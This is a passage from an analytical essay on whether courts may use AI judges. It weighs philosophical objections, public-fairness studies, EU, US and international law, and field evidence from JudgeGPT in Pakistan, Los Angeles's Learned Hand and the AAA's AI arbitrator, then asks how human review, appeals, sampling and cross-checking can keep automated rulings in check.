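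The same creatures could replace an economist who forecasts the stock market, because a forecast only has to be right.

The American law professor Eugene Volokh has defended AI judges against this kind of complaint. He thinks it is enough for the machine to produce persuasive reasons for its decision, whether or not they led to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that anybody can write a justification afterwards. He adds that in many cases nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and an outcome counts as right partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons. That seems correct for hard cases. If two rulings are equally defensible, the loser's main reason to accept the one she got is that somebody considered her side.

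The second premise is harder to defend. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says it holds for every future AI built on computation and data, because such systems only predict, including predicting what people would regard as the right decision. But Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it doesn't choose moves by predicting what people would play. He could answer that law has no clear winning condition like checkmate, so an AI judge has to learn from people. Even so, if a machine changed its ruling whenever a legally relevant fact changed and never otherwise, it would be hard to say what it lacked other than being human.

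A related reply is that a human judge's brain also runs on physical causes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that conscious reasoning can't be reduced to what neurons do, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to what its circuits do. Philosophers disagree about both claims. He also says that if human judges had no real reasons either, this would discredit all courts, not justify automated ones. That is fair, but the war-crimes experiment suggests that human judges don't always give their real reasons, so a right to those reasons would require changes in human courts too.

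One objection to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is that juries give no reasons. He calls this objection powerful and suggests some answers, such as that each juror has reasons even if the jury as a whole states none. He isn't sure these answers succeed, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

The parking fine raises a different problem for him. He argues that a traffic light doesn't decide who must stop, because the law already requires drivers to stop when the light is red. By the same logic, a law could exempt drivers from the fine if the ticket machine was out of order, and software could check the machine's fault log. He objects to payment orders that a judge copies from software, but an order that follows automatically when a debtor stays silent for 30 days, as in Latvia, seems closer to the traffic light than to the syntax monster.

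Ebrahimi Afrouzi blames court backlogs on underfunding, which is a political choice, and calls the choice between backlogs and AI judges a false one. Parliament can hire more judges, but until it does, the builder still has to choose between waiting for a human judge and accepting an AI one.

### Someone to answer for the decision

One objection to computer judges is that software has no job or reputation to lose. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots*, a paper about a survey in Kenya, mentions this objection and quotes the legal scholars Timothy Endicott and Karen Yeung, who define judgments as decisions "for which the decision maker has basic responsibility".

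Human judges are less answerable than this suggests. Secure tenure protects their independence but also makes them hard to dismiss, and in the United States people generally can't sue them for their rulings, even malicious ones. Courts deal with most bad decisions through appeals, and a country could allow appeals against a machine's rulings too. It could also require the government to compensate anyone the machine wronged. That would satisfy the driver, and the builder mainly needs an order he can enforce.

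Neither an appeal nor compensation replaces a human judge who knew the case and could have refused to give the ruling. This matters most when the law is cruel, because a judge who must personally impose a cruel sentence can resign or protest.

### A fellow member of the community

The Canadian scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen argue that the capacity to judge depends on belonging to the community whose members are on trial. Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes AI judges but rejects this argument, because colonial judges tried people whose communities they didn't belong to. His example shows that outsiders can judge, but not that they should, since many people under colonial rule thought foreign judges had no right to rule on their lives.

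One reason to care about membership is that a member has to live under the same law. A judge who enforces parking rules probably parks a car herself and could end up before another judge, while software never could. But judges don't share every risk. For example, a well-paid judge who orders an eviction is unlikely ever to face one.

People also accept being judged by outsiders when they have something to gain. Companies from different countries often choose an arbitrator from a third country, and several Caribbean states still send their final appeals to judges in London. If a person reviews his fine, our driver probably doesn't care where that person lives. The objection is stronger when a court applies the community's own standards, as a jury does when it decides what was reasonable.

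### Huq's doubts

Each of the four objections fits some cases better than others, so a right to a human judge in every case is difficult to defend. Huq (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* about government decisions more broadly, including welfare, bail and sentencing.

He considers whether human decisions are more accurate across the whole population, and whether people need them to take part and receive reasons. He also asks whether machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and whether they harm society. He finds that none of these concerns justifies a general right to a human decision. He also thinks that human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to, because people design every machine that decides, and that a demand for a human decision is a demand about *when* people get involved.

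One of his examples supports a right to a human decision, and another counts against it. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. In Flint, Michigan, a machine-learning tool was very good at finding defective water pipes, but in 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents, went back to human decisions, and found far fewer.

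Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on his article, describes his idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

Predictions are well calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. A court can check this for predictions of missed bail hearings, but no later event can confirm a ruling that a storm was "extraordinary". Calibration also doesn't settle every question of fairness, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

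Huq's argument is narrower than his title suggests. He thought machines could feasibly make decisions where there were many similar cases and enough past data, a condition that excluded many matters that courts settle by trial. Language models have since weakened that technical limit, but he never argued that trials should be automated. His doubts count strongly against a right to a human official for every decision, but much less against a right to a human judge in a criminal trial.

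Shany (2023) asks how supporters of new human rights have justified them, using the right to a human decision as his test case. He finds that they have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Several researchers have tried to measure public opinion, which is easier than settling the moral claims.

### What people think is fair

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that the public sees a proceeding before a machine as less fair than the same proceeding before a person, a difference they call the human–AI fairness gap. Participants seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Softer factors, such as whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective, explained less of the gap.

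The gap in perceived fairness between human and machine judges narrowed when the machine held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. Chen and colleagues conclude that in some circumstances people think a robot court is no less fair than a human one. If participants mostly cared about accuracy, a machine known to be more accurate might lose much of its disadvantage. That would count against the view that the public demands to be heard by a human.

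A larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested the compromise most courts would probably choose, in which a human sees an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. In two experiments, 7,651 people rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made in this way, by a human alone, or by an algorithm alone. The researchers assigned participants to these versions at random and also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, according to NJB's seminar announcement of the same title.

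Even minimal human review closed the gap. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals, so a court that looked only at average opinion would miss that black liberals remained unconvinced. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people rated AI judges as significantly less fair than human judges, but rated joint decisions by a human and an AI about the same as human ones.

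Chen and colleagues warn that their result also carries a risk of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Their participants gave courts credit for human sign-off whether or not it catches mistakes.

### Computer research for judges in Kenya

Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots* reports a survey of 2,246 people there, nationally representative by age, gender and region. The survey tested AI law clerks, which only assist a judge, rather than AI judges.

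Each participant read four short cases in which the wording of a rule and its purpose pointed to different results. In one, the government bans bodabodas (motorcycle or bicycle taxis) from shopping malls to prevent injuries, and a man rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. The court either convicts him or doesn't. Some participants read that "a legal researcher" had guided the court, and others that "a special computer program" had. All participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

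Decisions guided by the computer program scored 3.49 on average and those guided by a person scored 3.51, a difference easily explained by chance. The verdict mattered more, with decisions that followed a rule's purpose scoring 3.59 and those that followed its wording scoring 3.40. In Martin's case, though, people thought it more legitimate to find that he had broken the rule. Only one of the four cases, about sleeping in a train station, showed a bias against the computer, and it was about a tenth of a point.

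This is good evidence that Kenyans don't object in principle to a judge who uses computer research, but weak evidence about automated courts, because a human judge made every decision. No participant saw both versions, so none had to choose between a person and a program. The story also left out the risk that the program might invent a precedent.

### Acceptance and justification

Public acceptance has practical value, since people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. But a popular procedure can still be wrong. The participants who approved of a judge glancing briefly at a recommendation could not know whether the recommendation was sound. If their approval were enough to justify the procedure, a court could justify any algorithm's decisions by having a person sign them.

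Disapproval doesn't prove that a procedure is wrong either. Residents' distrust of the pipe-finding tool in Flint didn't make it worse at finding pipes. And the objections about being heard or having someone answerable would be just as strong if most people stopped caring about them. A defendant facing prison may be entitled to a human judge even if 90 per cent of the public would be happy for a machine to try him.

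### The law in Europe

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It treats similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, the same way. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, aren't classified as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must, among other duties, manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight.

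The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create a prohibition by itself, and no article of the Act expressly bans automated courts. The duties for these high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them.

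Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Latvia's automated debt orders presumably fall under the last exception, because parliament passed a law for them and debtors can object.

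In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The same argument might apply to a program's recommendations to a court if the judges relied heavily on them.

The GDPR doesn't cover criminal prosecutions. A separate EU directive does, and it also lets national law authorise solely automated decisions, provided the person can at least obtain human intervention.

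Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that Article 22 has failed at every purpose it might serve, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity. He wants the law to promote people's agency by means other than placing a human in the loop. Article 22's exceptions support part of his criticism, because a parliament that wants automated decisions can authorise them. But the exceptions also require it to do so openly and to provide safeguards.

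### International standards and India

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, promises people a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human, which nobody would have thought necessary at the time. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that a fair tribunal requires a human judge. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whose reports don't bind governments, though courts can cite them.

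In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published non-binding guidelines for the use of AI in courts. They also treat AI as an aid to human judges.

Some courts have set themselves stricter rules than the AI Act's. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, forbade the state's district judges to use AI tools to reach findings, grant remedies or decide cases. The ban rules out AI recommendations as well as automated courts.

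### Warnings from American judges

The United States has no general law like Article 22. The Wisconsin ruling in *Loomis* bars judges from letting a risk score determine a sentence, and Huq suggests that the constitutional right to a jury could also limit automation. If the government can't replace a jury with a judge against the defendant's wishes, it surely can't replace the jury with a machine.

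In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, also commented on judges' use of AI when it decided the election case *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. The trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI to help with some aspects of a Texas election case, though the appeal judges weren't certain it was this one. In remarks reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial*, they agreed with a senator that AI must not substitute for legal judgment, and added that the public must not perceive "that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". They did not rule that the trial judge had done anything unlawful.

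In October 2026 the same court took a Mississippi case away from Judge Henry Wingate. According to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), an opinion piece, his first order named people who weren't parties and quoted words that weren't in the statute, and the corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist. Wingate had said that a law clerk used AI for a draft that his court filed by mistake. But the appeal court said it reassigned the case because of his "impoverished legal analysis". It treated the episode as bad judging, and the reported passages don't give the parties a right to a decision free of AI.

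### What *Phillips v. Parlade* decided

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer who represented himself, claimed that a Nevada family judge, Mari Parlade, had let AI decide his motions. His evidence, according to Yona's *No Can Sue*, was that the judge had denied five motions as frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said that he had included the heading, but not in capital letters, and that only a machine would have missed it, though a hurried clerk could have missed it too.

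He sued Parlade in federal court. American judges have absolute immunity from such lawsuits unless they clearly had no jurisdiction or the act wasn't judicial. Phillips argued that a judge who delegates all her decisions to AI isn't performing a judicial act.

On 12 August 2026 the federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the case for good. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that this ruling concerned a case before Parlade (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). Phillips also cited no authority for his claim that using AI had put Parlade outside her jurisdiction. The allegation that Parlade relied totally on AI therefore didn't remove her immunity from this lawsuit.

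Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and she did not rule that judges may delegate decisions to AI or that a ruling made that way would be valid. Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that Parlade used AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, Volokh points out that litigants can still appeal such a ruling in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint against the judge. A litigant with stronger evidence of AI use than a heading in the wrong type could use either route to ask whether the Constitution requires a human to decide.

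## Whether human review can keep an automated court in check

Most proposals for AI in courts keep a person in charge, and laws such as the EU's AI Act will require human oversight. But a judge's signature doesn't show that she decided the case. If a program drafts a ruling denying the delayed passenger her 250 euros, and a judge signs it after 30 seconds, the program has in effect made the decision.

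A reviewer is really deciding only if she meets three conditions:

1. She has enough time to read the file as well as the draft.
2. She knows enough to find an error if there is one.
3. She is free to disagree with the draft.

A tax judge with a whole day to review a draft still fails the second condition if the draft depends on immigration law. A judge fails the third if she must write five extra pages whenever she rejects a draft, or if her superiors ask only about the times she wrongly overruled the program.

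Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee better decisions. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the risk score they could override.

The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of it in research on risk scores. But a draft ruling may be harder to reject than a score, because the judge then has to write a new one.

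### 1,559 judges in Pakistan

The largest test of such software in working courts comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the EU. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes JudgeGPT, a chatbot the researchers built with the country's judiciary using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the judge's question. Its answers link to those passages so that the judge can check them.

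The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups:

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Extra prompts per judge, compared with the group without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Six evening lectures on using the tool in court work | 212 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | 25 |
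| 182 | No | The same general course | – |

Judges used nearly 60 per cent of the prompts to ask for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided something and wanted help writing it up. In the remaining fifth, judges delegated judicial work, such as working out the right decision or writing an order with little input from them, even though the project was meant to assist judges. Training on the tool led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

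Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district where about 20 per cent of judges were trained JudgeGPT users, the median share, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none. That is 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,200.

The researchers calculated this figure by comparing districts according to the share of their judges who received the tool and the training in March 2024. They didn't compare the three groups for this figure because the court records cover whole districts and end in December 2024, before the two smaller groups began their courses.

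The estimate looks high. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them would have resolved nearly a third more cases, yet judges with the targeted training opened JudgeGPT only about three times every two weeks. A district's share of trained users also depended partly on how many of its judges volunteered, and districts with more enthusiastic judges may have been improving for other reasons. However, the researchers found no clear difference in trends before 2024.

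Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases from an average of 19.35, a drop of less than 1 per cent that is no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections. The absence of a rise is at least mildly reassuring, since rushed decisions might have led to more appeals.

Appeal rates are a weak measure of quality. About 98 per cent of the cases led to no appeal, but the losing party may have decided not to appeal because the ruling was right or because she had run out of money. A well-written AI draft might even persuade someone to accept a wrong ruling. How often higher courts overturn the decisions would be a better measure, but it will take years to find out.

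The judges kept the final say in every case, so the experiment tests assistance rather than replacement. It also gives an idea of how little time there would be for review. Before the experiment, the average participant decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case.

### Drafts in American courts

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey sent to 502 judges, randomly sampled from a study population of 1,738 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, about 62 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their work, most often for legal research, but only 22 per cent did so weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and judges who wanted to hide their AI use less likely. Only six appeal judges took part.

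The figures on preparation are more worrying than those on use. Among the judges, 45.5 per cent said their courts had not offered AI training, and 24 per cent had no official policy on AI in their chambers. In Pakistan, training strongly affected whether judges used the software for tasks whose results they could easily check.

A judge can keep control by deciding the case first and asking for a draft afterwards. Three judges, including Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the survey, describe working this way in Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a *Washington Post* report. The draft then can't influence who wins. But this also removes a check. A judge who struggles to write convincing reasons for her decision may realise that it is wrong, and she can miss that warning if software writes the reasons, because it will usually produce something plausible.

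A tool that proposes the outcome first carries a different risk. Los Angeles County's Superior Court is testing Learned Hand, which summarises civil motions and drafts tentative rulings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, half a dozen judges have access. They must review and edit a draft before adopting it, but don't have to tell the parties they used the tool.

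It is unclear how far the pilot has gone. The court told CalMatters (*California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, 2026) that it tests the tool on motions it has already decided. But the contract, worth about $314,000, also allows tests on live cases and use for two kinds of criminal motion. The company says it checks the tool for accuracy and bias, but had published no results by late May 2026.

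Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects that a draft influences a judge who hasn't yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that even a draft she rejects would become her reference point. Loaded dice had the same anchoring effect on German lawyers, but a draft ruling also comes with arguments.

The court replies that law clerks and research attorneys have always helped judges with drafts. Hochman thinks clerks' drafts sway judges too, so the problem isn't new. But clerks differ, while a single tool could sway every judge in the county the same way. The court could measure how much drafts sway judges by taking motions it has already decided and giving some judges a draft that favours one side and other judges a draft that favours the other.

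Learned Hand's maker says that a process called "Deep Verify" checks every sentence of a draft order against the sources it cites, and judges can follow the links themselves. These checks should catch invented cases but are less likely to catch a missing argument, because a draft can leave out the passenger's best point and still be correct in every sentence. JudgeGPT has the same weakness. Its search returns ten passages, and if the most important precedent isn't among them, the judge won't learn about it from the links.

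Federal judges Henry Wingate and New Jersey's Julien Neals both issued AI-drafted orders with serious errors. Neals attributed his errors to an intern's use of AI. Between them, the orders misquoted plaintiffs and misdescribed what one had alleged. Murph (2026) reports in *Guardrails First* that both judges told a senator the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review. Neals has since banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers.

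The lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors, which was easy because they knew what their own clients had alleged. If an order quoted everyone accurately but weighed the evidence badly, the problem would be harder to notice, because the order would look like any other ruling that the loser dislikes.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, has gone further than any of these courts. In November 2025 it launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties that need no witnesses. Both parties have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes roughly this procedure:

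1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and correct the software's summaries of them.
2. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the list of key issues, then comments on the software's analysis of each.
3. The software drafts an award, and the arbitrator revises it where needed and signs it.

The page says that the human arbitrator always decides the outcome. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) describe the AI's role more openly. Under these rules, the parties agree that the AI will make "a preliminary decision" for a person to review and finalise. The system therefore gives the human decision-maker a detailed recommendation.

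The reviewers should know enough to find errors. They are experienced arbitrators trained in checking AI analyses. The association's developers trained the software on more than 1,500 real construction awards. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), the association said the system was not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases. Letting the parties correct the summaries is also a good safeguard, since they know their own claims best.

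It is harder to tell whether the reviewers have enough time. An award is due within five business days after the parties finish commenting, and the rules set no minimum time for the review. The $2,500 charge for filing a claim has to cover the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay, so it can't pay for many hours of an expert's time.

The arbitrator may rewrite any part of the draft, which formally satisfies the third condition. But the software also selects the arbitrator who checks its work. A party can object to the choice on grounds such as bias.

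The parties never see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it. Under the rules, they agree not to call her as a witness in any lawsuit about the arbitration. After the award, she can correct slips such as a miscalculation but cannot reconsider the merits. The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent, but customers would learn more about the quality of the review if it published how often its arbitrators reverse the draft's outcome.

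A Canadian case shows how little a court can do afterwards. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an award in which, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal citation. The arbitrator was working on his own, outside the association's system. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court found he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

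The losing side also complained that the award broke the law on time limits. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court rejected that complaint partly because an arbitrator's legal error is not a reason to annul an award. If the software had made a legal mistake while citing real cases, the award would therefore probably have stood. Simson (2026) asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious blunders, in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. The arbitrator's notes and drafts might help, but arbitrators normally keep those private.

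### When the only check is an appeal

In some automated courts, a person reviews a decision only if somebody complains. Even an appeal judge with plenty of time and knowledge sees only the cases that people bring to her.

Suppose a program wrongly denies our passenger her 250 euros, and an appeal would cost her 150 euros in fees and time that she won't get back even if she wins. If she thinks she has an even chance of winning, the appeal is worth 125 euros to her on average, less than it would cost, so she gives up. The airline may well appeal a ruling against it over the same sum, because the result could affect thousands of other passengers.

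Unequal appeal rates can make an unbiased program produce biased results. Suppose it makes 500 mistakes against passengers and 500 against airlines. Airlines appeal 60 per cent of the mistakes that hurt them, passengers appeal 5 per cent, and every appeal succeeds. Afterwards, 475 mistakes against passengers remain, but only 200 against airlines. If the developers then use the successful appeals to improve the program, they will mostly remove mistakes that hurt airlines, and the program itself may start to favour airlines.

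A court may hear few appeals even if the program often makes mistakes. Most Americans sued by debt collectors, for example, never respond, and some of them could have won. Latvia lets debtors object beforehand, but this protects only those who receive the notice, understand it and act in time.

Appeals would be a better safeguard if they were free and the appeal judge decided the case afresh. Appeal judges normally accept the findings of fact made at trial, partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses, but that reason doesn't apply to software that only read the file. Free appeals with a full hearing could bring back the backlog, though. In a court with 15,000 cases a year, an appeal rate of 2 per cent, about the same as Pakistan's, would mean 300 hearings, and a rate of 30 per cent would mean 4,500.

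### If the reviewer can't understand the law

All these safeguards assume that somebody can recognise a mistake. Of the four meanings of "too complex to understand", only the last, an answer nobody can check, defeats human review completely. Review can still work even if specialists make many mistakes in their own field, because people often recognise an error once somebody points it out.

Reviewers would run out of time long before rulings became too complex for them to understand. If a judge has 37 minutes for a case and needs two minutes to check each step of a ruling, she can check 18 steps, even if she does nothing else. A 50-step ruling would take effect with most of its steps unchecked, although she could understand it in principle.

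**Parliament could limit the law to what reviewers can check.** It could bar software from applying any set of rules until reviewers had passed a practical test. Testers would plant errors in a few hundred sample rulings and see how many the reviewers found in the time they would have in court. If they found too few, parliament would have to simplify the rules or pay for more review time. Most of the lawyers who checked Catala code missed a planted error, so some existing law might fail the test.

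Of the three responses, only simplifying the law restores the reviewer's knowledge. But it could remove useful distinctions, such as the lodger rule that helps Anna. It also doesn't simplify the facts, so a fraud case with 40,000 emails would still be hard to check even under a short statute.

**Independent systems could check one another.** Suppose two programs each get 500 out of 10,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 950 cases, which go to human judges, and both will be wrong on about 25, which go undetected. If they share half their errors, they will disagree on only 500 cases, and 250 mistakes will go undetected. The court would see fewer disagreements and might think the programs had improved.

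CalMatters reports that Learned Hand already combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a court that wanted an independent check on it would have few other leading developers to turn to. Someone would still have to settle disagreements between the two systems. When the Pakistani researchers used language models to judge which of two court opinions was better, GPT and Gemini disagreed in 30 per cent of the comparisons without a tie. Two experienced lawyers disagreed about as often, in 27 per cent.

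A second program would be more useful if it had to flag the exact step containing the suspected error. The reviewer could then spend her 37 minutes on that step. This works only if a person can understand the step on its own, and even then a persuasive but false objection could mislead her.

A court with 15,000 automated rulings a year could pick 300 at random and have judges review them in depth. At five hours each, that would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The judges should decide each case before they see the program's ruling, so that it doesn't influence them.

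If they find six wrong rulings in the sample, the best estimate is that 2 per cent of all rulings are wrong, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. The sample is much better evidence than an appeal rate, because it includes people who would never have appealed. But at 2 per cent, roughly 294 other people would have wrong rulings that nobody had found. The court would need a duty to look for similar cases and reopen them, and an error rate above which it had to switch the program off.

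Reviewing only a sample of rulings gives reviewers more time for each one but no more knowledge. If competent judges can't tell after five hours whether a ruling is right, their reviews of 300 such rulings will be guesses. Sampling and cross-checking can therefore let a few capable reviewers oversee a large number of cases, but only if the law remains simple enough for some people to judge whether the rulings are right.

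### Judges who no longer decide routine cases

Judges learn to judge partly by deciding routine cases. In Pakistan, most judges in higher district courts were promoted from civil judge or magistrate. If software took over the routine cases, a judge promoted to review its decisions might never have decided such cases herself.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases a year, of which 900 are routine. If software decides those 900, her successor will need ten years to decide as many cases as she did in one. The remaining 100 are harder and probably teach more per case, but a reviewer of routine rulings needs to know what ordinary cases look like to notice when one is unusual.

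There is little direct evidence about how much skill judges would lose, though some federal judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they worried about it. Practice alone doesn't make judges good reviewers, because those who rarely learn whether they were right can repeat a mistake for years.

A court could deal with part of this by reserving a random share of routine cases for judges to decide without seeing the program's answer. The judges would keep practising, and comparing their rulings with the program's would give them some of the feedback they now lack. If the share were 5 per cent, a Pakistani judge with 115 cases a month would decide about six this way. Six may be too few to maintain a skill, and a larger share would use up more of the time the software was supposed to save.
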